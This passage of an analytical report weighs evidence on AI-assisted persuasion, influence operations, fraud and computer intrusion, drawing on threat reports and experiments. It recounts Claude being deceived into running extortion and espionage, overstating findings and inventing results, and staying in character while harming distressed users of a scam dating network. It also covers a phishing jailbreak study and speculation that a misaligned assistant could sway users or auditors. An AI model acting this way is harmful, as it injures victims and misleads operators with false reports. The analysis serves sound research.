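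The small gain from personal information is reassuring, since many people have feared that AI would tailor propaganda to each voter's weaknesses. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from tailoring, but in their study conversation added little to a single generic message, which conflicts with the gain of 41% to 52% in the larger study. The value of conversation may depend on how much new information the model provides.

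### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A model pushed to produce more factual claims presumably runs out of accurate ones.

In the 2026 experiments, readers' suspicions offered little protection against false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly readers felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. An operator who ignores accuracy therefore gives up very little.

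In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate deception. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models could raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also trusted the AI more after it argued for the conspiracy.

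Some other results were more encouraging. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs. But the accuracy instruction is a safeguard only if the developer controls it, because an operator running an open model can leave it out.

Participants also wrote mock social media posts. The model noticeably affected these posts when it argued people out of a conspiracy theory, but had little effect when it argued them into one. So people may not pass on a false message even when it changes their beliefs.

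### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

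An effect that lasts for months can't just be participants being polite to the researchers. But an operator who wants to influence an election would do much better to reach people in the last week before the vote than in the previous winter.

The experiments also differed from ordinary political conversation. Participants had agreed to take part, were paid and heard only one side. They talked to strangers, whereas people often discuss politics with someone they already trust.

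### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A field experiment removed some of these advantages. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

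Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert chatbot may have had no effect, and any effect was almost certainly much smaller than that of the open conversation. A rough calculation, assuming equal groups of about 1,050 people, puts the standard error of the difference between two groups at about √(2/1,050), or 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for covert persuasion would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow it.

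The covert group may have been persuaded less because it read much less argument, not because secrecy makes an argument weaker. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails gives it few openings to talk about economic policy. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, suggests that the amount of evidence people read matters more than whether they know its purpose. Participants' belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers had warned them that the AI would try to persuade them, which was not detectably less than without the warning. It fell by only 3.8 points when the AI gave no facts.

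Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. This conclusion is reasonable for people who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, but applies less well to those who ask one how to vote.

### Three influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to manipulate public debate, usually while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine of them in the same 2026 threat report that covers the scientists and weapons engineers.

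In one case, an operator used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. Anthropic links the platform to a technology company in Istanbul. It ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and it combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, or about 1,000 for each fake account. A client could buy all of those views without reaching any voters. The detailed targeting may also have been less useful than it sounds, since personal information added little in the experiments.

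A single supporter of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024, ran a much smaller operation in rural Bangladesh. A program had Claude invent news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 picture descriptions. The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories to turn into videos for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. A second program could schedule YouTube uploads a month ahead. Ordinary software kept the operation going, and the model didn't need to plan anything.

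The intended viewers were party supporters with limited literacy. Videos like these may strengthen loyalties more than they convert opponents, but that can still matter if it leads people to vote or makes them angrier at their neighbours.

The third case involved four accounts whose users produced material for Russian state media. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian-language articles, and also spread invented claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 parliamentary election. Another, who worked for a state-owned broadcaster, had Claude write captions, headlines and voice-over scripts, at least one of which went on air. These users already had editors and established channels, so Claude mainly helped each of them produce more. Anthropic matched one of Claude's texts to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views,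 but couldn't determine how much of the outlets' total output came from the model.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers often measure the reach of an influence operation with the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, published in 2020. It has six categories, based on how far the content travels from where the operators put it. Anthropic's ratings fall in the lower four:

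| Category | How far the content travels | Operations in Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Fake grassroots posts in Kenya |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | The Malaysian platform, a network of about 70 fake news sites, an Iranian opposition group |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Bangladeshi operation, Iranian state institutions, a campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates |
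| Four | Mainstream media | A pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | None |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

The scale measures where content appears, not whether anyone believes it. The Bangladeshi operation got its rating because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience, so Category Two seems to fit better. An operation in a low category can also target an important audience. The campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for a session of the UN Human Rights Council, where persuading a few dozen diplomats could matter more than getting a million views.

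Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. One network of fake news sites shows how easy it has become to produce text. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them, but few real people seem to have responded.

OpenAI had found much the same with earlier models. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject rated above Category Two. Many of the operators were getting no replies to their posts, so they used ChatGPT to write some.

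These findings cover only the operations that companies caught. Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still preparing it, and in several cases it banned them before they could build an audience, which partly explains the operations' low reach. An operation that succeeded unnoticed would look like ordinary public opinion and wouldn't appear in a threat report.

### The price of attention

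Legitimate campaigns, which don't have to hide, have also had trouble finding listeners. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how some American campaigns tried AI text messaging before the 2026 midterm elections, mainly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli notes that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign contacted replied to its chatbot. Of those who did, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, much longer than a typical conversation in the experiments.

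Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1.7% of them reply, and the chatbot wins over one in ten of those, gaining the campaign 170 supporters. A chatbot twice as persuasive would gain 340, but a tenfold increase in replies would gain 1,700. If only a seventh of the effect lasted until election day, the 170 supporters would shrink to about 24.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the costs more carefully by separating receiving a message from accepting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports their estimates, including the expense of reaching people, as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The saving is useful but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. If a campaign spends $60 per persuaded voter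 on finding an audience and $40 on the message, it would still pay $60 if a message of the same quality were free.

Better models may have improved these figures since. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But this was also a survey experiment, whose participants had already agreed to pay attention.

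Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion doesn't work outside experiments. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated advertisement is different from a conversation with an AI. The reply rates and the failed influence operations are much stronger evidence for the argument.

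Models can be persuasive where people have asked to hear arguments. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 of the marks users award to comments that change their view, or one for every 13 comments. The experiment was unauthorised, and the researchers dropped it after a backlash.

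An operator can also take over someone else's audience. The Iranian opposition operation copied a real activist's Telegram account, had a model learn the activist's style from about 8,400 posts, and used it to hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts didn't know AI was involved. They had more reason to listen than strangers would. The operation still rates only Category Two, because the scale doesn't measure how much people trust the apparent sender.

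The radio operation in the Central African Republic broadcast daily on FM and reached the existing audience of a station that Russia's Wagner Group had set up in 2017. Across Anthropic's cases, content reached the largest real audiences where state media distributed it. Governments and established broadcasters may therefore gain more from persuasive models than a lone propagandist does, even though the models save the lone propagandist more work.

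### Assistants that already have an audience

All of this assumes that the operator has to find a way into the conversation. Popular assistants have more than a billion users, who start the conversation themselves, so whoever controls such an assistant already has an audience.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that this could give power to the companies that supply the models. Even if two rival campaigns had equal access to the best AI, its developer could favour one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A government with influence over the developer could do the same.

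The covert effect of 1 percentage point then looks less trivial. If 20 million voters in a country used the same assistant, a shift of that size would change the opinions of about 200,000 of them, at almost no extra cost. That could decide a close election if the changed opinions became votes and no rival assistant shifted opinions the other way. Neither condition is certain, and the true effect could be zero.

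An assistant has a much better chance of persuading people who ask it about an election. Smithsonian Magazine reports that in an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, a six-minute chat with a bot supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards her. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved more than two points towards him. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland.

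Those bots had instructions to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared such instructions with ordinary informational conversations and found a large effect from the instructions but none from the ordinary conversations. A political slant picked up in training may therefore have little effect by itself, while a deliberate instruction from the people in charge of the model could have a large one. That would be misuse by the supplier, and the usual safeguards against misuse by customers wouldn't prevent it.

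A company would struggle to keep such an instruction secret. Researchers can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times and compare the answers, and employees can talk to journalists. A slight push on one subject, or one aimed only at certain users, would be harder to detect.

Persuasion also complicates the claim that a model with little agency can't do much harm in pursuing its own goals. A misaligned assistant wouldn't need tools or a long plan to influence its users, since a tendency from training could push millions of separate conversations in the same direction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also mention that a misaligned system might persuade its auditors. Auditors are few, but they resemble the participants in the experiments more than most voters do, because they too are paid to read what the model writes.

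## Fraud and impersonation

A fraudster can make a good living by winning over one reader in a thousand, whereas a political campaign that persuaded so few would probably lose. Finding those few takes a lot of patient work, because someone also has to write to all the people who won't pay. A language model can do much of that writing, even if it can't open a bank account or prove that it is a real person.

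### A dating network run by a model

Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes a network of more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build the apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. Messages used up a quota that users could refill by buying coins, so the studio earned more from longer conversations.

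The studio also recruited real people and mixed them into the same feed, about one for every three AI personas. These gig workers made live video calls and followed users back on social media, which convinced users that the app was authentic. The studio paid them for each call, follow and message. They didn't have to write much, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. When no real person was available, the software could show a recorded video instead. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

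The studio chose the audience, the prices and the fixed sequence of conversational stages that the personas followed. Claude only had to write the next message, which took very little agency. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made its money. In a few sampled conversations, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, but it stayed in character.

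Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent. The average was about 94 messages per person, but many users may have left early without paying anything.

### How many typists the network replaced

The number of typists needed for 2.36 million messages depends mainly on how long each message takes. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, had its own AI personas write messages of 10 to 30 words, so 20 words is a reasonable guess. Typing 20 words takes 30 seconds at 40 words a minute. If reading the previous message and thinking takes another 30 seconds, all the messages would take about 39,000 hours. A full-time typist works 80 hours in two weeks, so the studio would have needed about 490 typists.

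| Time per message | Typists working 40 hours a week | Typists working 12 hours every day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 82 | 39 |
| 30 seconds | 246 | 117 |
| 1 minute | 492 | 234 |
| 2 minutes | 983 | 468 |

These figures count every message as written by Claude, and they leave out breaks, training and supervisors. The ten-second row roughly matches someone who taps a suggested reply, as the gig workers did. A model that only drafts replies would therefore remove most of the labour, and letting it send them too would remove the remaining 80 or so jobs.

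Some criminals already employ more than 500 typists. But that many people need a building, food and managers, and any of the typists or managers might go to the police.

### North Korea's remote workers

The workers in a North Korean employment scheme were persistent and used a model for skills they lacked. They take remote technology jobs under false identities and send their earnings to the government, which uses the money to fund weapons programmes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how they used Claude to invent work histories, prepare for interviews and do the work once hired. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of their use, other programming 29% and interview preparation 10%. About 80% of the activity was consistent with their already having a job.

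Anthropic concluded that these North Korean workers could not write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. Its simulated examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley means. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. If Anthropic is right, Claude removed that limit, and this case is the best evidence that models have enabled people to commit fraud who could not have done so before.

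There are reasons to doubt this, though. The scheme is several years older than ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) cites a UN estimate that it has earned $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018, and a defector's account that each worker must bring in $10,000 a month. Together these imply about 2,000 to 5,000 workers. Chat records also show only what people asked for, and they may have been able to do some of it themselves. A competent programmer with three secret jobs might give Claude routine work too, and the most skilled workers would probably appear least in Anthropic's data. Anthropic doesn't report whether the workers lost their jobs after it banned their accounts, which would be better evidence.

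The workers also needed accomplices. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) describes "laptop farms", where people in the United States keep the computers that employers send, install remote-access software and log in for the workers when necessary. One farm in Arizona allegedly helped place more than 300 people in jobs. Like the dating network's gig workers, these accomplices provided a physical presence that a model couldn't.

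### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim over weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of this business operates from compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to message victims. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% found and befriended victims. The other 13% ran the business, took the victims' money and laundered it.

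All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. None described a compound that had fully automated the friendship stage, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Senior staff always handled the final theft, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

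Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 for conversation, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Participants sent most of their messages to the AI. They also trusted it more, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's.

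Those percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. Because everyone had both partners, the strength of this evidence depends on how much the two groups overlap. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which may also have affected the result.

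The trial's human partners were a weaker comparison than real scammers would have been, since real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and the rest had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial is reasonable evidence that a model can keep up a friendship for a week, but weak evidence of how much money it could steal.

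The dating network later automated similar conversations on a large scale, although it sold coins instead of fake investments. By 2026, model access may have become cheap enough to compete with human labour, at least for a studio that bought it through resellers. Automated detection will be difficult because friendly messages look harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance scams, and none of the filters identified any of the scams.

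### Phishing trials

Phishing messages pretend to come from a trustworthy sender so that the recipient will click a link or reveal a password. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, randomly assigned 101 people, recruited mostly through universities, to four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
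|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% |

The AI emails clearly beat the spam, but the comparison with experts is much less certain because each group had only about 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 28 in the AI's. The spam was also barely personalised, while the AI had researched each recipient online, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of good writing from the effect of good research.

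The cost figures may matter more. Researching and writing a personalised email by hand took about 34 minutes, and the automated system did it for about four cents. For 1,000 targets, that is 14 weeks of full-time work by hand, or $40 with the automated system. The saving is smaller when the targets have a lot in common. The experts got their 54% by sending everyone in their group the same email about a research project.

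Heiding and colleagues calculate the expected revenue from each target as m × p × q, where m is the money a successful fraud brings in, p is the chance of a click and q is the chance that a click leads to payment. The trial measured only p. If m were $1,000, p 54% and q 1%, an email would earn $5.40 on average. If the fraudster's time were worth $10 an hour, writing the email by hand would cost $5.67 and lose money, while the automated version would make a profit of $5.36. Cheap personalisation can therefore put people at risk who were previously unprofitable to target, even if the emails are no more convincing.

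In a later trial, described in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people (11%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18%) clicked a link. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows that such emails can work but doesn't measure uplift. The rate is close to the 12% for ordinary spam in the earlier trial. The populations were very different, but the similarity fits the idea that personalisation matters more than who writes the email, since the one email published in the paper was a generic offer of free coffee.

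Newer studies don't necessarily measure something closer to real fraud. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed, because its researchers had ethical concerns about targeting individuals. Such ratings are an even weaker measure than clicks of how often people would lose money.

Models can also help defenders. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But the legitimate sample was very small. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, which would be unworkable in an office, would still flag none of the 18 about one time in twenty.

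### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses reached $20.9 billion in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time and recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
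| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All reported crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

(In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as an executive to get a company to send them money.)

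The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. This leaves out victims who never realised they were talking to a model, and it can include people who wrongly suspect a cloned voice or who invested in a fake AI company. The FBI takes the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud to show that many victims don't recognise AI, but the gap would look the same if most of these frauds involved no AI.

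The $632 million figure is probably far too low. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. If the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical, AI plays some part in most of that business. But AI may not have caused the losses, because scam compounds of this kind were already making a lot of money without it.

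The trend in reported losses doesn't settle whether chatbots increased them either. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, then doubled over the next three years, a slower rate of growth. They might have grown even more slowly without chatbots, but their growth didn't suddenly accelerate when chatbots appeared.

Companies that sell fraud protection often publish much higher growth rates for AI fraud. These rates are weak evidence because they are usually based on what the company's own product detected. If a company finds 10 fake video calls one year and 200 the next, it can report an increase of 1,900%. But if it also doubled its customers and improved its software to catch five times as large a share of fakes, the number of fakes per customer only doubled. A high growth rate can also come from a tiny starting number,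 and it doesn't measure how much money people lost. These companies also have an interest in alarming their customers.

Official counts can be misleading too. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, nearly seventeenfold. Over the same period, phishing complaints from all ages fell from about 300,000 to 191,561. Criminals may have turned towards older people, but such a large difference suggests that how people report phishing, or how the FBI classifies it, also changed.

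### New fraudsters or more productive ones

Most of the evidence suggests that models have made existing fraudsters more productive. The compounds already had methods, staff and money launderers before they had ChatGPT. The dating studio used a model to do work that might otherwise have needed hundreds of typists, but it still had to build a business with payment systems and gig workers.

Beginners could also buy much of what they needed to commit fraud before chatbots could help. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200, and scam compounds gave untrained workers scripts to paste into conversations. Moving stolen money is often harder than getting these materials, and a chatbot can't supply a person willing to move it through their bank account.

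The North Korean workers are the most plausible exception, though they joined a government scheme that already had managers and accomplices. Language is another partial exception. A worker who knows no Portuguese can now befriend someone in Brazil, though this only gives an existing gang new victims. A small studio that could never have hired 500 typists may also be able to run a fraud that once required a large organisation.

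Fraud supports the concern about misuse even when would-be offenders have the knowledge they need, because they often lack labour. One missing skill can ruin a biological attack, whereas a fraudster can fail with thousands of people and still profit from the next one. Doubling the number of conversations could nearly double the income if there are enough people to take and launder the money. If senior staff could handle only 20% more victims, income would rise by about 20% however many conversations the model held.

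Police records could help show whether models are bringing in new offenders, since the proportion of people caught for fraud who had no previous involvement in it should then rise. But Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. Newcomers may also be overrepresented in the records, because beginners' mistakes could make them easier to catch than the people who run scam compounds.

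## Computer intrusion: from adviser to agent

A model used for fraud only has to write the next message, but an intruder has to find a weakness in a company's network, get in, work out what is there and take what is valuable. Each step depends on the results of the one before. In 2023 a model could give an intruder advice and code, but the intruder had to carry out the steps. By 2026 agents were doing most of that work. The change may have come early in this field because everything happens on computers, so the work isn't physical and the result of each attempt is usually clear within seconds.

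### The cases of August 2025

One case in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report is close to the older pattern. A Chinese group spent nine months attacking targets in Vietnam and appears to have got into major telecommunications companies and government databases. The group used Claude at nearly every stage, but as an assistant that gave technical advice, wrote code and analysed results.

The same report describes a person in the UK who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic said the seller had "only basic coding skills" and concluded that they could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. The seller chose the product, set the prices and found the customers, who would choose the victims.

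If that is right, Claude gave a would-be criminal an ability that usually takes years of training. But Anthropic inferred the seller's lack of skill from what the seller asked for, as it did with the North Korean workers. It also doesn't say how many copies the seller sold or whether any buyer used one. Criminals could also buy ransomware from others, so this seller may have added little to the number of attacks.

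In the report's main case, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data. The criminal supplied the motive, a file of preferred methods and a false story about authorised security testing. Claude decided how to get into networks and which data to take. It also studied the victims' finances to set the ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes.

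Jacob Klein of Anthropic told The Verge that one person had done what would once have taken a team, and that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. Three months later, Anthropic said of its findings on this kind of operation that people were still very much directing the work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the model took part in every stage while the operator kept telling it what to do next.

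### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

People chose the targets, built the scaffolding that let many copies of Claude work together, and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then explored the networks, found weaknesses and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It needed a person's approval before exploiting a weakness, using stolen passwords to go further into the networks, or taking the final selection of data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

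If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many intrusions. In two examples in the report, the human share appears even smaller. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator contributed about 4% or 5% of the total time and could have run roughly 20 such jobs at once. These estimates exclude the time needed to build the scaffolding and choose the targets.

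It also leaves out the checking that the operators had to do. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and supposedly important discoveries that turned out to be public information. Anthropic called the need to verify Claude's results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts doubted the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Some experts in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought the company had played down the human role, perhaps as marketing.

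The figure of 80% to 90% depends on how one counts. Anthropic inferred the model's independence partly from the speed and number of its requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for a person to approve each one. But an ordinary scanning program also makes thousands of attempts without supervision, so speed and volume alone don't show that the model made its own decisions. A person who takes five minutes to approve a break-in also makes a more important decision than the software that spent hours preparing it. Anthropic published no logs that would let outsiders check the figure. The exact human share is therefore open to doubt, but agents can carry out intrusions, since some did so in 2026 with nobody directing them.

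### Espionage and theft in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian espionage operation that needed even less routine human work. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments associate with Russian foreign intelligence. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority in North Africa.

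Agents prepared and sent deceptive emails, watched for victims who responded, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products detected the group's tools, and revised any that were detected. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the agents' standing instructions. In most of the operations in the report, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents returned.

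| Case | What people did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Vietnam | Ran the attacks | Advised, wrote code and analysed results |
| Ransomware seller | Chose, priced and advertised the product | Supplied the programming skill |
| Extortion | Set the goal and preferred methods, and directed the work | Decided how to get in, what to take and how much to demand |
| Chinese espionage | Chose targets, approved key steps and checked results | Did 80–90% of the tactical work |
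| Russian espionage | Set the aims and refined the agents' instructions | Ran most of the routine, from preparation to theft |

The operator's part shrank over this period, partly because models improved, but how much an operator delegates also depends on what the operator wants. In the extortion case, Claude made strategic decisions that the Chinese spies later kept for themselves, even though the spies automated more of the labour. A criminal who wants money from anyone may be happy to let a model choose the sum, whereas an intelligence service cares which secrets it gets and whether anybody notices.

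Agents also kept working without the repeated prompting that a chatbot's user had to provide. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, built a system that searched for unknown flaws in security products even while they were away. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, copied login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. According to Anthropic, operators like these often don't understand the systems they steal from and leave the details to the model.

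Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases better support a slightly different claim, that a few people can now do the work of many. The Russian spies were professionals, and one of the students had been an intern at a security company. There are too few cases to show how much skill the typical attacker has.

### The 832 banned accounts

A larger sample comes from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts:

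| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and through which product |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences |

The score adds its parts, whereas a risk chain multiplies them, so a zero in one part doesn't cancel the others. A curious beginner who produces a dangerous program by accident might score 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. The sum is 50, but the product would be zero. Anthropic wanted such a case to attract attention. The drawback, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, because there is no comparison group.

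The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic thinks people were using Claude for more dangerous work, but accepts that better detection may have contributed. The share above a cut-off can also rise sharply when scores rise only a little. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about 6 points in the average would account for the whole increase.

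A user's technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* adds that the least-skilled users used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. One explanation is that the model supplies the expertise that unskilled users lack.

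Errors in measurement may also have weakened the correlation. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert in a hurry can write a prompt that looks like a beginner's. If only half of the variation in the skill grades and 70% of the variation in the rest of the score reflected real differences, the true correlation would be 0.28 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.47.

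Anthropic also included only accounts with enough detail to classify. If it tends to notice users who are either highly skilled or doing obvious harm, the unskilled users in its sample would be unusually harmful, which would make skill look less important than it is. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) points out that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so they may also be missing from the sample. Above all, nobody has calculated the same correlation for attackers without AI, so there is no way to tell whether 0.28 is lower than it used to be.

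Most of these users had not handed whole operations over to Claude. About 67% used it to write malicious software, but only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those 54 averaged a score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample. The Chinese espionage group scored the maximum of 100, even though some low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffolding, which let the model link the stages together. Building such scaffolding took skill in 2025, but free software now reproduces much of it.

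### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In all of these cases, a person wanted the break-in, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions that nobody had wanted.

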